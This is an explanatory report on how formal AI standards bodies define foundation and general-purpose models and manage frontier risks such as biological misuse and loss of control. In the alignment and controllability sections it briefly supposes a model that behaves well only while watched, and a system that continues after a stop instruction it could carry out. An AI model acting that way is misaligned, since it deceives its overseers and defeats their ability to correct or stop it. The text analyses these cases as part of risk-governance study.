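# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in Formal International Standards

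## Formal standards and frontier AI risk

A formal standard is a document that gives rules or guidance for common and repeated use. A recognised standards body approves it through a consensus procedure. Formal standards cover subjects ranging from the dimensions of shipping containers to how companies check quality, and a specialised international committee has been writing them for artificial intelligence since 2018. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Auditors certify companies against some standards, and regulators rely on others for technical detail that legislation leaves open.

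Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. The most capable models may also have abilities that endanger public safety on a large scale. This danger comes from a few models built by a few companies, so it is an unusual subject for standards bodies, which mostly write for whole industries.

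### The bodies that write AI standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). It is part of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies, more than 800 individual experts, 40 publications and 61 active projects. At the end of 2020, ISO had counted 31 participating members, 16 observers and six publications. By June 2026, ISO's online catalogue of the committee's work listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. The programme has not necessarily shrunk from 61 projects to 49, because the catalogue omits early study items that the business plan may have counted.

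Countries vote in SC 42, each through one national body. The US body is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also runs SC 42's secretariat. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee for information technology standards, gathers the American experts and works out the US position on drafts. Other countries have similar "mirror committees", such as LITD 30, through which the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) sends India's opinions on SC 42 drafts. Working groups write the drafts. Irish convenors lead the groups on foundational standards and on trustworthiness, an American leads the one on data, and a Chinese convenor leads the one on computational approaches.

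Outside organisations can join as liaisons. IEEE, the OECD, the European Commission and the Partnership on AI have a form of liaison status that lets them comment on drafts and propose new projects but not vote. The procedural rulebook, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), reserves liaison status for non-profit and intergovernmental organisations, so a company that trains frontier models cannot join in its own right. Its staff can join a working group if a national body or a liaison organisation appoints them, and those a national body appoints act in a personal capacity.

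Europe has a parallel committee, CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), a joint body of two European standards organisations. It writes European AI standards, including those the European Commission has requested for the EU AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The two committees share some work. In 2022, SC 42 set up a group to look for projects it could develop with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN draft standards jointly (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

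The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also publishes its own AI standards. Individual engineers and companies take part in its standards programme without going through a national body.

### What a document can require

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a document's type limits what it can require or recommend. International Standards can contain requirements, and so can Technical Specifications, which committees publish when a subject is still developing or when they cannot get enough support for an International Standard. Technical Reports provide only information and may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. To meet an urgent market need, committees can also issue a Publicly Available Specification, which can be a text that an outside organisation has already published. Approval takes only a simple majority, and within six years the committee must convert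 the specification into another type of document or let it lapse.

An amendment changes part of an existing document and leaves the rest closed to comment. SC 42 is amending ISO/IEC 22989, its 2022 terminology standard, to add generative AI.

In a standard, the choice of verb determines how binding a sentence is. ISO/IEC's 2021 drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, which are objectively verifiable criteria that a user must meet to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. IEEE's drafting language is similar; Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* treats "should" as equivalent to "is recommended that". An auditor can fail a company for ignoring a "shall", but not for ignoring a "should" alone.

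The same rules allow only verifiable requirements and exclude phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. A committee therefore could not properly write that a model shall be sufficiently safe against misuse by terrorists. It would have to name a test and specify a passing result, but for several frontier risks the tests are new and specialists dispute what the results mean.

### From preliminary work item to publication

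An International Standard passes through up to seven stages. The examples below show where SC 42's projects stood in ISO's catalogue in June 2026, except for the preliminary item, which comes from the business plan.

| Stage | Document | What happens | Example from SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee studies a topic without committing itself to a project; the item lapses if it has not moved on within 24 months | Taxonomy of computational methods for natural language processing |
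| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Process assessment model for the AI life cycle (just approved) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | Red teaming of AI systems |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, in several rounds if necessary | Addressing risks in generative AI systems |
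| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote over six weeks; technical changes are no longer possible | Human oversight of AI systems |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish the text | AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) |

Technical Specifications and Technical Reports skip the enquiry vote, and a committee can skip the final vote on an International Standard if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical change. The central office cancels a project that doesn't reach the approval stage within 36 months of joining the work programme, though this limit can be extended once by up to a year. Time spent as a preliminary work item doesn't count towards the limit, so a topic can take five years or more to go from first study to published standard under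 the rules.

### How much agreement consensus needs

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not have to reach unanimity.

The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists and whose opposition counts as coming from an important part of the interests concerned. It must try in good faith to resolve any sustained opposition it finds. ISO/IEC state that such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and if the leadership can't resolve it, it can record the objection and proceed. If consensus on a revised committee draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to advance it. The objectors can appeal.

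In a formal ballot, a new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. If all 49 participating members voted, 17 votes against would stop a proposal. The enquiry and approval stages keep the two-thirds rule and also require that no more than a quarter of all votes cast be negative. If only those 49 members voted, 13 votes against would defeat a draft. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without reasons do not count at any stage. One or two determined countries can therefore slow a text down, but they cannot defeat it in a vote without allies.

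### Four kinds of frontier risk

Four kinds of risk recur in the literature on frontier AI. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary text that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, lists the same four. One is that a model could substantially help untrained people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or speed up the work of people who already have the training. Another is offensive cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems at a speed or scale that human attackers could not manage alone.

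Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike the weapons and cyber cases, it does not require a malicious user, because it can start with the system's own behaviour. Large-scale harmful manipulation means using AI to change the beliefs or conduct of very many people against their interests, for example through tailored deception during an election. It is probably the hardest of the four to define, because ordinary advertising and political campaigning are also meant to persuade.

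All four differ in kind, not just in severity, from the problems that AI standards have traditionally dealt with, such as biased decisions or poor data. A model trained on well-documented data can treat every group of users fairly and still explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen.

### What counts as coverage

Almost any text on risk management can be read as covering frontier risk if the reader is generous enough. Four narrower questions give a more useful answer:

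1. Does the text's scope reach the developer of a general-purpose model?
2. Does it name the hazard?
3. Does it give a threshold or a test?
4. Does it require an action when the threshold is passed?

The first question is whether a standard covers the company that trains a model, which is often not the company that builds a product on it. A good standard for hospitals that buy diagnostic software may place no duty on the developer of the underlying model, even though only the developer can test that model before anyone else can use it. Many SC 42 texts clearly cover developers. For example, the ISO/IEC JTC 1 business plan describes ISO/IEC 42005, SC 42's guidance on impact assessment, as suitable for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

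However, a standard can easily apply this broadly without ensuring that developers address a particular hazard. If a standard requires every organisation to identify and treat its AI risks, a frontier developer could use it to study biological misuse. But the developer could also fill its risk register with privacy and bias, never test for biological misuse, and perhaps still satisfy an auditor. Naming biological misuse in the standard at least partly prevents this.

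A threshold defines how much of a dangerous capability is too much, or at least how a developer should determine that. Developers try to set such thresholds for their models, with varying precision, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. The last question is whether crossing a threshold leads to further assessment, stronger safeguards, or a halt to training or release. The verb matters because "should consider further safeguards" and "shall not release" both name an action, but only the second is a requirement. A Technical Report cannot meet this criterion, whatever its subject, because the rules bar it from requiring or recommending anything.

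### The claim about disagreement

One possible explanation is that specific material on frontier risk sits outside formal standards because the formal bodies cannot agree on it. This makes two claims, that the material is outside those standards and that disagreement is the reason, and each needs its own evidence. On the first, no title in SC 42's June 2026 catalogue contains "frontier" or "general-purpose". Titles are weak evidence, though, since the draft on risks in generative AI could deal with any of the four hazards. The working group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) in its long-range plan, with a horizon of five years or more.

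Neither fact shows whether members disagreed. If disagreement were the cause, the procedure should have produced failed ballots with written reasons, sustained opposition in the minutes, or a Technical Specification where the committee had wanted an International Standard. None of these would exist if nobody had proposed the subject, or if the committee had thought it too immature to standardise. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart because ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login for committee members.

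## How terminology standards define foundation and general-purpose models

A committee writing a rule for frontier models first needs a term that distinguishes them from other models. SC 42 keeps its shared terms in ISO/IEC 22989, which is still in its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The document only establishes terms and describes concepts, but the committee's other work uses its wording. For example, ISO/IEC's specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) applies its definitions and adds 31 more.

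CEN approved ISO/IEC's vocabulary unchanged as a European Standard in June 2023, and its members had until that December to withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO/IEC's corrected French version of December 2025 fixes only the translation. It also carries the label "horizontal document", which ISO gives to texts it expects many committees to use.

### The vocabulary before generative AI

The 2022 edition came out that July, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts or decisions, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The applications it describes are fraud detection, automated vehicles and predictive maintenance, all of which have tasks that are chosen before the system is built.

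Two entries classify AI systems by breadth. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". This definition does not require human-level ability. According to a note to the entry, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can. An ordinary chatbot of 2026 arguably meets the standard's weaker definition. The AGI topic in SC 42's long-range plan presumably refers to the stronger sense.

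The entry on autonomy comes closer to the literature on loss of control. ISO/IEC reserve the term for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that only works without supervision is often called autonomous in everyday use, but ISO/IEC call it automated. A car that drives itself to an address its passenger chose is therefore automated but not autonomous. The entry does not link autonomy to any hazard. It also fits awkwardly with the definition of an AI system, because a system that had replaced its goal would no longer be working towards objectives that people had defined. The EU AI Act's definition avoids this problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives".

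Controllability is the vocabulary's other term for the relationship between people and a running system. The online glossary *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces the entry, which describes a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in the system's functioning. Intervention must be possible, but the entry sets no condition on how often it succeeds, so a stop command that works nine times in ten still allows someone to intervene. The difference between possible and reliable intervention may be small for a machine tool with a mechanical switch, but it accounts for most of the disagreement about frontier systems.

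### What the generative AI amendment adds

On 27 October 2023, ISO/IEC registered a project to add generative AI to the vocabulary. National bodies voted on the resulting draft, ISO/IEC's *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025), from 25 August to 17 November 2025. The draft adds 17 definitions, many of them for techniques such as diffusion models and self-attention. Four of these definitions are relevant to who a standard covers.

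The simplest term is "AI model", which the draft defines as a model used in an AI system. The 2022 edition defined a model only in the general scientific sense, as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something. A separate term makes it easier to write rules for a company that trains a model but leaves others to build the finished product. Read strictly, the definition excludes a model that its developer has trained but not yet built into a system. This probably matters little in practice, because a developer needs some software around a model even to test it.

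The draft defines a generative AI system as one based on techniques and models that aim to generate new content, such as text, audio, code, video or images. It counts a new way of expressing existing information as new content, so a system that answers questions from a company's own files also qualifies. The definition specifies the kind of output a system produces but not how capable the system must be.

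The draft's closest equivalent to a general-purpose model is the foundation model, an AI model "that can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks", which may all be in a single domain. According to the notes, developers typically build such models by training on a large amount of data, and the uses do not necessarily involve generative AI. The definition sets no minimum for data, computing power or performance.

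ISO/IEC define a large language model as a machine learning model with a large number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) that encodes how natural language works and supports a variety of language tasks. They add in a note that such models can require significant computing power to train, but do not specify how many parameters count as "large" or how much computing power counts as "significant".

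The draft's 17 definitions do not include frontier AI, dangerous capability or systemic risk. The draft also adds nothing to the vocabulary's list of trustworthiness terms, which includes control and controllability. The explanatory clauses may include some material on misuse. According to the summary on the website that sells the draft, they cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and refer to a separate security standard for details.

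ISO/IEC 23053 is a framework that describes how AI systems that use machine learning fit together, and the draft vocabulary refers readers to it for more on some training methods. A draft amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 also covers generative AI and went to a vote on the same dates as the vocabulary amendment.

### Alignment as the draft describes it

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The draft adds two sentences about alignment to the clause on societal impact. The first describes AI alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned" with human values, expectations and "human-centric objectives". The second describes "safety alignment" as the subset of AI alignment concerned with implementing safeguards within the system and its use.

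The first sentence defines alignment using the word "aligned", which doesn't much help a reader who doesn't already know what it means. It also concerns use and outcomes, while much of the research concerns what the system is trying to do. These can differ, as when a model produces acceptable outcomes throughout testing because its developers are watching, and behaves differently later. The draft's wording makes it hard to say whether such a model was aligned during the tests.

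The sentence on safety alignment groups together measures that specialists usually keep separate. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents and training that makes the model less likely to deceive its operators are both safeguards within the system, but the filter would do nothing about a model with unintended goals. Since the draft doesn't name the harms the safeguards should prevent, a developer could describe a profanity filter as safety alignment without contradicting the text.

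Still, the passage is a small advance because it gives SC 42 a word for the subject. But it is in the explanatory clauses rather than the numbered definitions, so another standard cannot cite it as a defined term in the usual way.

### Where the amendments stand

ISO/IEC had not published Amendment 1 by mid-2026. In May, ISO/IEC's project entry still showed the stage reached when voting closed in November 2025, and in June ISO's catalogue also listed it at the enquiry stage. The schedule for ISO/IEC's European edition of the draft gives a publication date of 17 March 2027, the same as for the companion amendment to ISO/IEC 23053. If that date holds, adding generative AI to the vocabulary will have taken almost three and a half years from registration.

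No revised text is public, so it is unknown whether the wording has changed since the vote. Changes are quite possible, because national bodies can attach comments to their votes and the drafters must respond to them. The final definition of a foundation model could therefore be narrower or broader than the one discussed here.

ISO/IEC registered Amendment 2 to the vocabulary on 26 October 2025, while voting on Amendment 1 was still open, and assigned it to SC 42's working group on foundational standards. It registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 the next day. Amendment 1's title includes "Generative AI", but the titles of the two new projects give only a number, and nothing public shows what they will cover.

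The new terms will not apply in every standard as soon as they are published. Under ISO/IEC rules, a standard that cites another by year refers only to that edition. The 2024 controllability specification cites ISO/IEC 22989:2022, so SC 42 may have to revise the specification before the new definitions formally apply there.

### The AI Act's categories and thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses narrower categories. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

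Both definitions refer to a wide range of tasks. The draft ISO/IEC definition includes tasks a model could do after someone adapts it, and the tasks can all fall within a single domain. Under the Act, the model must already be able to do the tasks competently, and they must be distinct enough to show significant generality. A model that needs adaptation to do a wide range of tasks can therefore be a foundation model without being a general-purpose AI model.

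"Significant generality" is still a matter of judgement. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with an indicative test based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows for exceptions, such as a model that transcribes speech, which passes the compute threshold but is not general-purpose because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

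The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, including assessing and mitigating that risk. It defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, with a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models.

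The compute threshold is a quick way to sort models, but the legal category rests on capabilities. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as benchmark performance and number of users.

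### Three models under each definition

A laboratory could train an image-recognition model on labelled photographs, using about 10^21 operations. A hospital could then retrain the model's last layers to read X-rays, a factory to spot cracked parts, and a conservation group to count seals. The model would still only recognise things in pictures.

Next, take an open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

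6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This is about seven times the Commission's indicative figure and about a fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold. The third model is a current frontier model that can write software, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little help. Developers rarely publish training compute for such models, so the figure used here, 3 × 10^26 operations, is an assumption.

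| Definition | Image-recognition model | Mid-sized language model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, weaker sense (ISO/IEC 22989:2022) | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
| Foundation model (draft Amendment 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model (draft Amendment 1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basis of a generative AI system (draft Amendment 1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model (AI Act) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
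| Presumed high-impact capabilities (AI Act) | No | No | Yes |

The draft definition of a foundation model fits all three models. The image-recognition model qualifies because reading X-rays, inspecting machine parts and counting seals are plausibly a wide range of tasks in one domain, and the draft explicitly allows uses that do not generate anything. The draft's other terms and the Act's category of general-purpose AI models exclude the image-recognition model but group the mid-sized language model with the frontier model. Only the Act's test for high-impact capabilities separates the frontier model from the other two. The stronger sense of AGI would not separate them, since no current model can perform every task a human can.

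The Act's test doesn't measure danger directly. Imagine a fourth model, trained on genetic sequences with 10^24 operations, which biologists adapt for many kinds of research. It might help someone design a more dangerous virus. But it doesn't generate language, images or video, so it fails the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model, and its compute is too low for the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The broad ISO/IEC definition would include it as a foundation model. A standard on biological misuse that copied the Act's categories would probably miss this model, while a standard for all foundation models would cover it, along with the seal counter.

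A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Which models count as "the most advanced" changes over time, and one that qualified in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later. The 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission amends it, as the Act allows. Developers also learn to get more capability from the same compute, so models below the threshold can come to match older ones above it.

### Writing standards without a term for frontier AI

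A committee drafting a new standard can define terms that the shared vocabulary lacks. The controllability specification, for example, takes the term "controllability" from ISO/IEC 22989 and adds "safe state" and "out of control state". A safe state does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. An out of control state is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions", for reasons that include interrupted communication, limited resources and security problems.

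These definitions work well for a drone that loses its radio link, but are less suited to a system that receives an instruction to stop, can carry it out and continues anyway. The word "cannot" suggests a broken or disconnected machine. Because the list of reasons is open-ended, a reader could interpret the word more broadly, but a developer could just as reasonably conclude that a system that still receives commands is not out of control. ISO/IEC also use "loss of control" to define a safe state, but do not define the term itself.

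Separate definitions of the same term can also diverge. The specification notes that "control" has different meanings in SC 42's documents. In the specification, it means an outside agent acting on a running system. In ISO/IEC 23894, the committee's guidance on AI risk management, it means an organisation's ability to restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. If three working groups each defined dangerous capability, a developer might have to test against three definitions.

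Borrowing existing definitions avoids some of this. The controllability specification takes its definition of functional safety from an existing IEC standard, and a new document on frontier risk could take "systemic risk" from the AI Act. This would be natural for a European committee writing in support of the Act. SC 42 might find it harder, because its members would be adopting one jurisdiction's legal category, with a compute threshold that the European Commission can change without their agreement.

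The remaining option is to write requirements for foundation models or generative AI in general, without a separate category for frontier models. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would then cover both a frontier developer, for which it is sensible, and the laboratory with the image-recognition model, for which it is absurd. A committee that can only address both together has good reason to drop the requirement or soften it to "where appropriate", and the softer wording would apply to the frontier developer too.

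Any working group can work around the missing term by writing a scope clause that applies only to foundation models above a stated level of capability or compute, and defining that level in the same document. The draft vocabulary makes this somewhat easier than before by providing "foundation model" as a starting point. The group would still have to decide, without help from the vocabulary, where to set the level and how to measure it.

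### The case for neutral vocabulary

SC 42 has good reasons to keep its vocabulary broad. ISO/IEC 22989 is for every kind of organisation, including companies that use AI only to predict when a pump will fail, and very few of its readers will ever train a frontier model. Terms that describe what a thing is also last longer than terms that rank it. If a standard defined frontier AI as the most capable models at a given time, a model could leave the category because a competitor released a more capable one, even though the model and its dangers had not changed.

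ISO/IEC's drafting rules also prohibit definitions from containing requirements. A term such as "dangerous capability" comes close to breaking this rule, because calling a capability dangerous implies that someone should act on it. A committee may find it easier to agree on what a foundation model is and debate the dangers elsewhere. Regulators can then add their own thresholds to the neutral term, and engineers in different countries can still understand one another. A broad term can also cover hazards that a narrower legal category misses, as with the genetic-sequence model.

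These arguments are better reasons for defining "foundation model" broadly than for leaving out a narrower term. The vocabulary already contains both "general AI" and "narrow AI", and in 2022 SC 42 defined AGI, one of the most contested terms in the field. The draft passage on alignment shows that SC 42 will also describe a contested idea when enough of its members want it in the text. A term for severe risk doesn't have to contain an instruction either. A definition of dangerous capability could describe an ability that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and leave the response to other standards. The public record does not show whether anyone proposed such a term for Amendment 1.

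## ISO/IEC standards for AI risk and management systems

SC 42's vocabulary defines terms, while a separate group of standards covers what an organisation should do about AI risk. Most of these describe a process for finding, judging and responding to risks, and for keeping records. They can apply to a frontier developer without mentioning frontier AI, because the developer decides which hazards to examine and how much risk to accept.

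### Which texts contain requirements

| Document | Subject | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Managing any kind of risk | Any organisation | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Managing AI risk | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | AI management systems | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Requirements |
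| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Assessing the impact of AI systems on people and society | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Auditing and certifying AI management systems | Certification bodies | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Covering safety in standards | Committees that write standards | Rules and advice for drafters |

The AI risk guidance is based on ISO 31000, which ISO (2018) wrote for any activity in any industry. Its instructions to organisations use "should", and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard is not a management system and does not set requirements.

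ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023) applies this guidance to AI. It keeps ISO 31000's clause structure and adds advice where the drafters thought AI needed it. For three of the eight principles (integrated, structured and customised risk management), it offers "no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". The free preview ends partway through the clause on organisational arrangements, before the clause on the risk process. The table of contents shows that the risk process clause follows the same steps as ISO 31000, but its AI-specific advice is mostly behind a paywall. JTC 21 adopted the text unchanged, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) made it a European Standard. That status alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

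ISO/IEC 42001 is different because a company can be audited against it. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation pursues its objectives. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares developers' policies with risk standards, points out that risk management is only one component of such a system. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives advice on one of the assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

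### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be positive, negative or both, according to a note in the identical edition published by Slovenia's standards institute (SIST, 2018). A product that sells better than expected therefore counts as a risk, as does one that injures its users.

Guide 51 belongs to a different tradition, product safety, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. It defines tolerable risk according to the current values of society, whereas under ISO 31000 the criteria for judging risk should reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges that the two meanings of risk often cause confusion.

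The difference matters for catastrophic risk because most of the victims would have no connection to the company. The product-safety tradition counts their deaths directly as harm. Under ISO 31000, the deaths count through their effect on the organisation's objectives, which may not include protecting the public. ISO also tells organisations to consider their obligations, stakeholders' views and the consequences for people outside, but each organisation decides how much weight to give these.

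### Setting the context and the criteria

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each trained a new general-purpose model that answers laboratory questions well. Each wants to know whether its model gives novices serious help in developing a biological weapon. The companies and the figures below are invented.

In ISO's process, the developer first defines the scope of its assessment, including "specific inclusions and exclusions", and then examines its context, including the law and its contracts. For AI, ISO/IEC add factors such as technology trends, the societal and political implications of deployment, and how a company makes its models available. They also advise developers to track further uses of their systems, but accept that contracts and intellectual property can limit this.

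These prompts lead a developer to consider how customers will get access, and so to notice that a chat window, a programming interface and downloadable model weights give a malicious user very different opportunities. But the developer decides what the assessment covers. Alder includes versions that customers have retrained and the model without its safeguards, while Birch assesses only its own chat product. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear how a developer should establish context for a model that isn't tied to one application.

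Next come the risk criteria, the terms of reference for judging whether a risk is significant or acceptable. ISO ask the organisation to decide how much risk, and of what kind, it will accept in pursuit of its objectives. The factors it should consider include:

- how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood;
- how it will determine the level of risk;
- how it will treat combinations of risks;
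- whether its measurements are consistent;
- its own capacity.

The list specifies the topics a developer should consider but sets no values for them. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the organisation's governing body defines the overall risk appetite. For a private company, this usually means the board decides how much biological risk the company may create for everyone else.

Alder decides that the risk is unacceptable if access to the model at least doubles novices' success rate on a set of planning tasks, compared with novices who have only the internet. Birch decides that it is unacceptable only if at least half of the novices with the model succeed. Alder can justify its criterion as a measure of what the model adds, and Birch can justify its own as a measure of whether novices become reliably competent. Each company can apply its criterion consistently, and ISO's advice on consistency does not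 require companies to use the same criteria.

### Identifying and analysing the risk

Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. ISO 31000 lists factors to consider, including threats, vulnerabilities, capabilities, indicators of emerging risks and the limits of the organisation's knowledge. The organisation should also identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control". This is probably the most useful sentence in the standard for biological misuse, since it prevents a developer from excluding the hazard because an attacker, not the company, would be to blame.

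ISO also calls for relevant and up-to-date information. Ziosi and colleagues add that, under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should review public information on comparable systems in the market. A developer that did this in 2026 would almost certainly come across biological misuse, which other developers discuss at length. Still, neither standard lists hazards that every developer must examine, so a smaller company with no biologists might never consider biological misuse.

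Developers run their tests during risk analysis. ISO describes this step as covering the likelihood and magnitude of consequences, the effectiveness of existing controls, and the analyst's confidence in the results. The techniques can be qualitative, quantitative or both. ISO warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, especially those with severe consequences, and advises using a combination of techniques.

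Each company recruits 200 people without training in biology and gives them planning tasks that involve a harmless organism. Half have only the internet and half also have the model. In each trial, 10 of the 100 people with only the internet succeed, compared with 24 of the 100 who also have the model, so the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

This result measures a capability, which is only one part of the risk. A simple estimate of the number of additional successful attacks each year would be:

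additional attacks = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

The trial says little about the first two terms, and gives only indirect evidence about the third, because planning a harmless experiment is much easier than building a weapon. Suppose both companies put the added chance of success at 0.001. Alder assumes 50 serious attempts a year and expects a tenth of them to get past its safeguards:

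50 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.005, or one additional attack in 200 years

Birch assumes five attempts and expects a hundredth to get through:

5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one additional attack in 20,000 years

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 although the trial results are identical. Criteria expressed as attacks per year would not remove this difference between the companies, because each would still supply its own assumptions. ISO partly addresses this by saying that organisations should consider, document and communicate to decision makers their assumptions, exclusions and the limitations of their techniques. Birch's board should therefore learn that its reassuring figure depends on a guess about how many people will attempt an attack, though the board is left to decide whether to believe that guess.

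### Evaluating, treating and reviewing the risk

Risk evaluation compares the results of the analysis with the criteria. The model multiplied novices' success rate by 2.4, so the risk is unacceptable under Alder's criterion. Birch classes the same result as acceptable because 24% of its assisted novices succeeded, well below its limit of half.

ISO 31000 lists five decisions that can follow risk evaluation: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk more, maintain existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. Alder chooses treatment and Birch maintains its controls. Each records its decision and has the appropriate level of the organisation validate it. Under ISO 31000, top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board, are accountable for overseeing that work. Both companies can truthfully say they followed the guidance. An outside biologist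 may think Birch's choice is careless, but ISO 31000 sets no numerical risk limit that the biologist could use to dispute it.

Treatment offers an equally wide choice. The table below applies ISO's options to the example.

| Option in ISO 31000 | What a developer could do about biological misuse |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Stop training the model or decide not to release it |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Release it more widely because of its value to medical research |
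| Remove the source | Remove hazardous biology from the training data |
| Change the likelihood | Block dangerous requests and check who is asking |
| Change the consequences | Help to fund vaccines or the detection of outbreaks |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Release the model with no new safeguards |

The list of options includes both withholding the model and releasing it unchanged. ISO gives no order of preference and advises weighing the benefits of each option against its cost, effort and disadvantages. Insurance is poorly suited to this case because it protects the company's finances but leaves the public as exposed as before.

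Guide 51 is stricter in one respect because, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, it ranks the ways to reduce risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Under this ranking, Alder would first consider removing the hazardous knowledge, then relying on a filter, then adding a warning to the terms of service. Guide 51 also separates the evaluation done before safeguards are in place from the one done after. But the guide is written for standards committees, so its ranking binds a developer only if a committee writes it into a standard that the developer follows.

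After treatment, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treats it further. If no option works well enough, ISO 31000 recommends that the organisation record the risk and keep it "under ongoing review". For an ordinary business risk, such as an unreliable supplier, that may be all anyone can do. But a developer whose safeguards keep failing can also withhold the model. ISO 31000 offers this as an option but does not require it, even when no treatment works well enough.

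The last step is monitoring and review, though ISO recommend it at every stage of the process. ISO/IEC stress this for AI because some systems keep changing after release, and they advise developers to follow new research. That advice suits biological risk, because a new way of retraining a model could defeat Alder's safeguards a month after launch. Each organisation still plans its own reviews, so Alder might repeat its trial after each major update and Birch only once a year. Reports to stakeholders take account of how sensitive the information is. Neither company has to publish its criteria, so outsiders may never find out that the criteria differ.

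### The objectives and risk sources in the annexes

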